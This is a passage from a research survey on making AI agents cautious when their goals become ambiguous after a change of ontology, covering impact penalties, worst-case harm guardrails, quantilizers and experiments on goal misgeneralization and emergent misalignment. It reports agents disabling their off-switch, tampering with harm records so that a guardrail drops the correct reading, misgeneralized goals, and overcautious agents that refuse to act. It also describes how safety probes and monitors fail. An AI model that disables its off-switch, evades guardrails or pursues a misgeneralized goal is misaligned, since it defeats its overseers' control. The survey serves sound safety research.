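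and the agent maximizes

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × penalty(*s*, *a*)/scale(*s*),

where *R* is its main reward, *λ* is the strength of the penalty and the scale is usually the sum of the *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅).

Suppose a factory robot has two auxiliary goals and could collect 10 from each if it did nothing now. Forcing a jammed machine would change these amounts to 4 and 12. The penalty is 6 + 2 = 8 and the scale is 20, so with *λ* = 0.67 the robot loses about 0.27 of reward. The penalty counts increases as well as decreases because an agent that disabled its off-switch would become better able to pursue almost any goal.

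Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small gridworlds. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent pushed a crate into a corner where it got stuck, bumped into a person and disabled its off-switch. An agent that planned ahead with the penalty got the best outcome in all five. A simpler version that learned by trial and error failed only the off-switch test. The auxiliary reward functions assigned random numbers to states, and five such functions were enough to prevent side effects.

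The auxiliary goals are functions of the agent's states, so an ontological crisis leaves them as undefined as the main goal. Unlike the main goal, random auxiliary goals don't have to represent anything in particular, so designers can draw new ones over the new states instead of translating the old ones. However, the penalty then depends on how finely the new ontology divides the world.

In a made-up example, an agent's old ontology has two states, one with a vase intact and one with it broken. The agent can break the vase but can't mend it, and each auxiliary goal gives each state a random reward between 0 and 1. While the vase is intact, the agent can settle in the better of the two states, which is worth 2/3 on average. Once the vase is broken, only one state is left, worth 1/2 on average. The penalty for breaking the vase is the share of average value lost, which is about 25%. The new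 ontology also distinguishes 1,000 arrangements of the dust on the floor, which the agent can rearrange as it likes. The agent can now reach 2,000 states while the vase is intact and 1,000 once it is broken. The best of 2,000 random rewards averages 0.9995 and the best of 1,000 averages 0.9990, so the penalty falls to about 0.05%, 500 times smaller than before, for the same physical damage.

Designers could instead use auxiliary goals that matter to people. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent to handle vases, clean and make widgets, and then using what it learned as the auxiliary goals for a more ambitious task. Such goals wouldn't be swamped by dust, but the agent's concept of a vase would have to survive the change of ontology. Goals defined over camera images would need no translation, but the agent could preserve its ability to see an intact vase by keeping a photograph of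 one.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), a caution term takes strict priority over the task. The term is based on auxiliary utilities, which are required only to be diverse. Even a penalty of 0.05% would then stop the agent from breaking the vase to do its task better, but avoiding equally small side effects of ordinary work would also take priority over the task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the strength of a similar penalty during use, in response to observed failures. This might restore a penalty that an ontological crisis had weakened, but only after some harm.

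*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation protects only the agent's own future options. An agent could seriously hurt someone without much affecting what it could do later. The paper instead puts a constraint on harm to others first and examines when a certificate of safety survives changes in how a learned system implements it. That question is close to the one an ontological crisis raises, and few other papers on safe agents address it.

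### The most worried plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply worst-case reasoning directly to harm. They compare the problem to a committee whose members have different theories that fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which, and a majority vote could overrule that member. If the committee instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, it can't underestimate the danger.

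In practice, theories aren't equally plausible, so the method drops the least plausible ones. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction *α* of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. A guardrail then rejects an action if any remaining theory predicts harm with a probability above some threshold.

For example, suppose four theories have probabilities of 0.7, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, and predict harm from an action with probabilities of 0.001, 0.02, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. With *α* = 0.02, the guardrail keeps the first three theories and estimates the risk at 0.3. The probability-weighted average of all four predictions is only about 0.027. With a threshold of 0.1, the cautious guardrail rejects the action, while one that uses the average allows it.

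Bengio and colleagues prove that if *α* is less than *δ* times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the guardrail always keeps the true theory, so the true risk never exceeds the guardrail's estimate. If the true theory started with a probability of 0.1 and *α* is 0.02, the guaranteed probability is only about 80%. Raising it to 95% requires an *α* below 0.005, but the guardrail then also keeps the fourth theory, which raises the estimate to 0.9.

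This theorem allows the kind of data to change over time, but it requires the true theory to have a nonzero initial probability and every theory to assign a probability to harm. An ontological crisis could break the second requirement without anyone noticing. Suppose a program defines harm as damage to bodies made of indivisible atoms. A theory without such atoms contains no such bodies, so it predicts a harm probability of zero for every action. The guardrail uses the old theory's harm estimates while that theory is still plausible. Once the evidence refutes the old theory, the guardrail drops it and approves every action. The agent becomes less cautious as it learns more because the remaining theory is right about physics but wrong about harm.

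One remedy is to treat the meaning of harm as uncertain too. Bengio and colleagues suppose that the distribution over theories includes ambiguities in the definition, so each theory would combine a view of physics with a reading of "harm". If two readings predict the same observations, their relative probability never changes, so evidence about physics can't eliminate either one.

The paper discusses a difficult pair of this kind. On one reading, the harm variable means that harm has occurred, and on the other, that somebody has recorded it. The two agree as long as the recording process works. If someone tampers with it, the data follow the records, so the evidence starts to favour the second, incorrect reading. But the guardrail probably keeps both readings until the first failure if *α* is small enough. If the correct reading also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can reject the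 first attempt, which it has to do because a successful attempt would produce evidence for the incorrect reading.

More recent papers by the same authors move from formal definitions of harm to ordinary language. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail that favors the safest option when some interpretations of a policy suggest harm. The guardrail would also reject questions whose premise is very improbable, because their answers may be meaningless. After an ontological crisis, that rule could catch some questions asked in the old terms, such as whether an action is dangerous given that atoms are indivisible.

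*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the probabilities of statements in ordinary language. Its guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much compared with staying silent. Everyday words may keep their meaning through a change in physical theory better than definitions in terms of atoms do. But the paper lists requirements for turning raw text into suitable statements without giving a finished method. Its safety argument also depends on what the evidence supports, which may differ from the truth. If nothing in the evidence suggests that a substance is poisonous, a perfectly honest predictor can estimate that releasing it is unlikely to cause harm.

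### Two readings of "carbon"

None of these papers applies worst-case reasoning to translations of a goal, but a simple example shows how it would work. The diamond agent has learned about nuclei and can't tell whether "carbon" meant only carbon-12, with six protons and six neutrons, or any nucleus with six protons. It has three plans. The first makes 10 tonnes of carbon-12 diamond but destroys 10 tonnes of diamond made of heavier carbon. The second makes 7 tonnes and destroys 1, and the third makes 1 tonne and destroys nothing.

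| Plan | Carbon-12 only | Any nucleus with six protons | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that chooses the plan with the best worst case takes the second plan. Compared with the first plan, it gives up 3 tonnes if the narrow reading is right and gains 6 if the broad one is. An agent that averages over the readings would take the first plan if it gave the narrow reading a probability above 2/3. The cautious agent has the advantage of not needing these probabilities, which no experiment on carbon could settle because they concern what the designers meant.

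But suppose neither reading is correct. The designers wanted usable diamond tools, and the second plan grinds up tools to seed new crystals, so its true score is −20. The rule gives no protection because the agent never considered the correct reading. If the agent had included that reading, and the first and third plans scored 2 and 1 under it, the three plans' worst-case scores would have been 0, −20 and 1, and the agent would have taken the third plan.

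The readings also need the same zero point. If the narrow reading counts only the change in the amount of diamond, but the broad one counts the total stock, which starts at 100 tonnes, the broad scores become 100, 106 and 101. The narrow reading then always gives the lowest score, so the agent takes the first plan. Scoring every reading relative to the result of trusted behaviour would fix this, provided the agent can translate that baseline correctly.

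A quantilizer could rank sequences of moves by their worst-case score. In the corridor with the weak floor, suppose the agent can't tell whether its goal is the right end or the fourth cell. Each of the two successful sequences scores 1 on one reading and 0 on the other, so all 16 sequences have a worst case of 0. A quantilizer that breaks ties in proportion to base probability returns to its base distribution, with an expected damage of 1. If the agent instead averaged the scores, giving each reading equal probability, the two sequences would tie for first. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/8 would take each of them half the time, with an expected damage of 8.

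Taylor's bound also covers readings that nobody considered. If people would choose the tool-grinding plan once in 1,000 times, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses it at most once in 100, so the expected loss is at most 0.2 instead of 20. Quantilization and caution over translations therefore protect against different mistakes, and an agent could use both.

### Noticing the change and asking people

An agent could stop and ask instead of acting on the best worst case, but it would first have to notice that its goal has become ambiguous. Armstrong calls it *model splintering* when a move to a new model leaves an idea or goal from the old one undermined or underdefined. For example, a simple theory may treat all gases alike, while a better one has different equations for different gases. "One litre of gas" then splits into one litre of nitrogen, one litre of oxygen and so on, and a goal about "gas" may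 not specify which of them matters.

Armstrong thinks that when an agent's concepts splinter, it is a good time for the agent to be cautious or ask for feedback, but that idealized agents tend to miss these moments. An agent that considers every computable world-model is always shifting probability between programs, so the shift from classical to quantum physics doesn't stand out in its calculations. Cohen and Hutter's agent has this limitation. It asks the mentor when it thinks the mentor might earn more reward, and that may not coincide with a concept splintering.

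A detector for splintering would miss some failures that occur without a change in features. In a discussion of Armstrong's idea, one commenter described an image classifier that is trained only on black cats and white dogs and learns to tell them apart by colour. It fails on a white cat, although its set of features hasn't changed. Designers would therefore want to detect new surroundings as well as new representations. The same commenter warned against expecting any measure of uncertainty to flag every dangerous situation in advance, and Armstrong replied that he sees detection as a matter of degree.

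A cautious agent could check whether several translations of its goal disagree about a plan. De Blanc kept only the best map between the two corridors, but the agent could keep all the reasonably good ones and ask a person whenever they gave a plan very different scores. With a tolerance of 2, the diamond agent would ask about the first plan, whose scores differ by 10. It would go ahead with the second, whose scores differ by 1, even in the version where that plan destroys tools. Agreement is weak evidence if all the translations come from the same method and share its mistakes.

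Asking people what they want works best if they have a preference that they haven't fully expressed. Armstrong distinguishes this from a preference that is itself underdefined. The designers of the diamond agent may never have cared which carbon nuclei they got. Their answer would then be a new decision, and it might depend on how the agent phrased the question. People may also lack the agent's new concepts. Pärnpuu's medieval engineer couldn't say whether a machine built to fight witches should fight bacteria instead unless the machine first explained what bacteria were, and its explanation would depend on the same uncertain translation that made it ask.

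To consult its programmers, the agent also has to identify them. Arbital points out that the definition of a programmer would be part of the agent's goal system, so a change in the agent's representations can break that definition too. An agent that identified its programmers as certain things made of carbon atoms might find only quantum fields and have nobody to consult. A subtler mistake would be to consult the wrong thing, such as a program that answers the programmers' email.

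One way to stop the regress is to define the mentor by a physical channel. Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't need a concept of a person, because when it defers, the next action comes from outside and the agent learns from what happens. This still works however the agent's theories change, but the agent can't tell whether the right person is at the controls. The proofs assume only that the mentor follows a policy from a fixed set, and an intruder might meet that condition as well as the programmer does. Another option is to describe the programmers in a way that the agent can reapply to each new model, such as "whatever caused this program to be written". This requires every new model to represent causes in a form that the agent can search, and nobody knows how to ensure that.

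### When caution stops everything

All these methods have settings at which the agent does almost nothing. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal afterward. The penalty is then as large as the scale, so the reward for finishing is 1 − *λ*. With *λ* above 1, the agent never finished its task. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high *λ* and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. This is sensible in a fixed environment, but it wouldn't work if a crisis changed the size of the penalties after deployment, as in the vase example.

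Bengio and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a simulated game. At each step, an agent chose one of ten actions. The actions' average rewards depended on a hidden rule, which was one of 1,024 that the agent considered possible. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the game exploded and ended. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 steps, a guardrail with *α* near 0 rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. With *α* near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as averaging the rules' predictions, sometimes better and sometimes worse. So worst-case reasoning had no clear advantage in this game, even though the true rule was always among those the agent considered.

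A limit on the risk of each action can also be too loose over a whole game. Many explosions still occurred with a guardrail that used the true rule and allowed a 10% risk per action. Twenty-five actions with that risk would cause at least one explosion about 93% of the time.

Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier study by Gaskett, which found that always assuming the worst did more harm than good. Their own agent relies on its mentor to avoid this. Some of its world-models might predict that all rewards will stop at step one million, whatever the agent does. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep such a model, every action at that step has a worst-case value of zero, so it has to ask the mentor for help. One step later it has received a reward and can discard the model. The interruption is brief if a mentor is available, but without one an arbitrary prediction would leave the agent stuck.

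If a practical system judges novelty by its own features, a change of ontology could cause many such interruptions at once. After the temperature agent adopts quantum physics, every room it has heated safely for years could look new to it. If it asks about each one, people will have to answer many questions about a world that hasn't changed, and they may start approving without looking. The agent could recognize the familiar rooms if it also compared situations by sensor readings, although two rooms with the same readings can still differ in ways that matter.

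The agent also has to do something while it waits for an answer. In the ward for premature babies, an agent that switches off the heating until somebody explains what "temperature" now means could do more harm than one that guesses. Keeping the nurse's last setting would be safer for a few minutes, but not for a whole night if the weather turned cold.

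## What do experiments on goals that fail in new conditions show?

No published experiment seems to have tested a quantilizer, or any other mild optimizer, in an ontological crisis. The closest thing researchers have tested is goal misgeneralization. As in an ontological crisis, a goal that used to lead to the right thing now leads to something else. In most of these experiments, though, the trained network stays fixed and only its surroundings change.

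### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for collecting a coin. In the 100,000 training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When tested on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but they generally ignored the coin.

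An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent, which got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

It's hard to say which goal such an agent has learned. Langosco's agents had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values near the end wall, and these hardly changed when the researchers added or removed a coin. But when they made the wall permeable, the actor went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The actor had apparently learned to move right, and the critic had apparently learned to value reaching the wall. A quantilizer needs a single utility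 function to rank actions, and a trained network may not contain one.

More varied training helps a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much better at getting the coin when just 2% of the training levels placed it randomly. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in test levels.

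*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to select such levels automatically, using *regret*, the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's score. If the coin is in plain view and the agent runs past it, the regret is 10, so a method that selects for high regret will train the agent on that level. If nobody can reach the coin, the regret is zero. A method that selects for the agent's lowest score might choose the impossible level, which teaches the agent nothing about coins. The paper shows that training on the lowest scores can leave the wrong goal in place when some levels offer little reward to anyone.

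### Why weaker pursuit doesn't find the coin

Quantilizing an agent whose goal is to reach the end of the level makes it pursue that goal less strongly, but doesn't change the goal to getting the coin. The quantilizer may still collect more coins than a maximizer would if its base distribution comes from people who were trying to collect coins.

Suppose people play levels where collecting the coin ends the game. They get the coin 90% of the time, reach the end without it 2% of the time and die 8% of the time. A misgeneralized goal ranks reaching the end first, surviving in any other way second and dying last. A maximizer never gets the coin, and neither does a 0.02-quantilizer. A 0.1-quantilizer gets it 80% of the time, which is worse than the 90% from imitating people. With *q* = 0.5 it gets the coin 96% of the time, because the misgeneralized goal still correctly ranks dying last. The quantilizer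 collects coins only because the people it imitates do. If they had also learned to run right and ignore coins, no choice of *q* would fix that.

Quantilizing can also limit damage along the way. If people very rarely knock over bystanders, a 0.1-quantilizer will seldom do so either, even if that would get it to the end fastest.

### Penalties and early stopping

No published experiment seems to test whether a KL penalty, early stopping or less reinforcement learning reduces goal misgeneralization in a game like CoinRun. The closest recent work is on *emergent misalignment*, in which a language model trained on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, also starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Emergent misalignment is related to goal misgeneralization, but its training examples are themselves bad, and the question is how far the bad behaviour spreads.

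Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of subtly harmful answers, with and without a KL penalty towards the original model. Another language model judged the results. The percentages of misaligned answers were:

| Training data | Unrelated questions, no penalty | Unrelated questions, KL penalty | Trained task, no penalty | Trained task, KL penalty |
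|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 51.60 | 25.69 |
| Legal | 25.29 | 2.21 | 22.73 | 8.73 |
| Medical | 19.75 | 1.58 | 51.73 | 35.77 |
| Security | 26.25 | 2.04 | 16.83 | 6.57 |

The penalty cut misbehaviour on unrelated questions by more than 90% in every case, although each figure comes from a single run. It also made the model learn less of the task it was training on. That is welcome when the task is harmful, but the penalty does not depend on whether the task is harmful.

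One of the harmless tasks is especially relevant to a change of ontology. Kaczér and colleagues gave the model algebra problems in which the symbols for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing had swapped meanings. Without a penalty, the model learned to answer 30% to 38% of these correctly, but with the penalty it answered at most 1% correctly. The penalty kept the model close to its old behaviour, and therefore to the symbols' old meanings, even though the task required new ones. The penalty doesn't reduce performance on every task, since it slightly improved the model's score on questions about texts in Faroese.

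The penalty works against emergent misalignment because it keeps the model close to the original, which already answers unrelated questions well. CoinRun has no earlier agent that knows to look for coins, so there is no comparable model to stay close to. Kaczér and colleagues got the best overall results by mixing carefully chosen examples of good behaviour into the training data. This reduced misbehaviour on unrelated questions by 94.3% on average and barely affected performance on the trained task. As in CoinRun, the additional examples showed the model which behaviour to generalize.

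Early stopping is another way to limit optimization. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two. It appeared in seven combinations of model and random seed, usually after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven, stopping early avoided detectable misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model would have learned. The other two kept 75% and 87%.

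The researchers found the stopping point by testing each saved version of the model for misalignment. This only works for failures that designers know how to test for, which would exclude a change of ontology that nobody foresaw. Stopping early may also hide a problem rather than prevent it, since an early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one under adversarial prompts.

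Other results are less encouraging. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tried different learning schedules and found no strong runs that behaved better on broad questions while learning the narrow task equally well. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalizes changes in selected internal features of the model, but misalignment can return if training continues long enough. Emergent misalignment itself may also be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but that this was largely an effect of the length of responses in the training data.

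### Asking for help at the wrong moment

An agent with a misgeneralized goal could ask for help when it reaches an unfamiliar situation. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin always at the end of the level and an expert agent with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever its uncertainty passed a threshold, the expert chose its next move.

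The researchers tried five ways to decide when the agent should ask for help, each measuring uncertainty from the probabilities the agent gave to its possible moves. The agent got more coins with any of the five than it did alone, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked for help at the far right wall, after it had already passed the coin. It rarely asked when it saw a coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was what differed from training.

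Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, a program that learns what training observations look like and flags unusual ones. It worked better on the agent's internal representation of the screen than on the raw image, and both versions beat the move-based measures. But asking at random did about as well as the anomaly detector and significantly better than the move-based measures. Random requests probably helped because many came early in the level, before the agent made its mistake.

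To find out how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. Both did far better than asking at random. One received the screen as input, and it asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the first agent's internal representation. It asked 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one, mostly near ledges, where coins often happened to be.

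Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state probably doesn't represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, since the second program might have missed information that was there. Langosco and colleagues found that the coin's pixels occasionally did affect the critic's estimates in their own agents. If the conclusion is right, it's a serious problem for conservatism, because an agent whose ontology leaves out what its designers care about has no reason to become uncertain when that thing moves. Asking the mentor at random avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the agent's ontology, but it uses a lot of the mentor's time, which Trinh and colleagues didn't account for in the agent's reward.

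### Keeping two readings of the goal

Armstrong and colleagues, whose company works on *concept extrapolation* (safely extending learned concepts to new conditions), tried to keep both interpretations of the CoinRun reward. Their agent first learned which situations were rewarded in training, then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins without receiving any reward. The company's algorithm, ACE, compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate reward functions, roughly "reach the right-hand end" and "get the coin".

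One version of the agent maximized the average of the two candidate rewards and got the coin in 65.42% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. For another version, a person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the right reward. That agent then trained on its own estimate of the chosen reward and got the coin in 71.70% of levels. It sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, so at least part of the improvement wasn't accidental.

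A single choice by a person was enough because the algorithm had already found the right interpretation. If both candidates had been about walls, the person could only have chosen between two wrong interpretations. Averaging the two interpretations works better in CoinRun than it would in de Blanc's corridor, because an agent can often pursue both the coin and the right-hand end in the same level.

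The evidence is limited because ACE is proprietary, its agents trained on test levels that the standard agent never saw, and the figures are the company's own. The better version still missed the coin in 28% of levels.

### Reusing a controller or probe

All the CoinRun experiments change the agent's world. A few other experiments are closer to an ontological crisis because they change the agent's representation and keep the world almost the same. In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) split trained driving agents into an encoder, which turns images into an internal representation, and a controller, which turns that representation into steering and speed. They then connected one agent's encoder to another agent's controller.

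Without translation, the combined agents averaged between −49 and 351 points in a car-racing game. The average was just 175 even when both agents had trained on the same green background and differed only in their random seeds. *R3L* (2024) also found that separately trained agents represent the same game too differently for their parts to be joined directly.

Ricciardi and colleagues then fitted a translation map using *anchors*, which are pairs of images of the same situation, one for each encoder. With the map, the average scores rose to between 626 and 859, and the green pair scored 822. This is encouraging for goal translation, but the researchers knew which images matched, while an agent in an ontological crisis may not. The same method did much worse in a moon-landing game, perhaps because a small translation error can cause a crash. The experiment also translated inputs for a controller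 already trained to drive, so it doesn't show what happens when an agent searches for actions that score highly under a translated goal. Such an agent might choose actions that score highly only because of errors in the map.

Similar evidence comes from *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's internal activity. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 more steps of training the model, although the information was still fully recoverable. But *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that harmfulness probes fitted to a base model still worked on models derived from it by distillation, a kind of further training, even though the representation had rotated. A change of representation therefore doesn't always break what depends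 on it, and designers would have to test each case.

Testing can miss the cases where a measure fails. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a probe for factual answers in Gemma 3 27B. They then replayed conversations in which a model made strange claims, for example that it was a god. In these conversations, the probe rated false answers to questions about the conversation's topic as more factual than true ones. Its ratings for general science questions stayed roughly the same, so a designer who tested it only on those would have concluded that it still worked.

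If a quantilizer used a reversed probe as its utility function, it would choose from the worst actions instead of the best. In the example with 1,000 actions and utilities from 1 to 1,000, a 0.1-quantilizer with a reversed ranking averages a utility of 50.5, compared with 500.5 for imitation. Taylor's bound on hidden harm would still hold.

### An experiment that would test the question

The car-racing game could provide a direct test. Researchers would record 10,000 drives by people, of which perhaps ten end in a crash, and train a reward model to score drives from one encoder's representation. They would then score the same drives from a second encoder's representation in three ways: with no translation, with a map based on a few anchors, and with a map based on many. The simulator, not the reward model, would count crashes.

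A 0.1-quantilizer would pick from the 1,000 drives with the highest scores. At most ten of these could be crashes, so its crash rate couldn't exceed 1%. Taylor's theorem already guarantees this limit, but the experiment would show how close the rate came to it. If the new scores were unrelated to crashes, about one of the top 1,000 drives would be a crash, for a rate of 0.1%. A rate near 1% would mean that the change of representation had moved dangerous drives to the top. The researchers could also check whether the chosen drives were better or worse than the average human drive, which no theorem settles when the translation is bad.

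In a harder version, the agent would steer for itself, quantilizing at every step over a learned model of human driving that also used the new encoder. The base distribution would then change along with the goal, and the agent could reach parts of the track where no person had driven.
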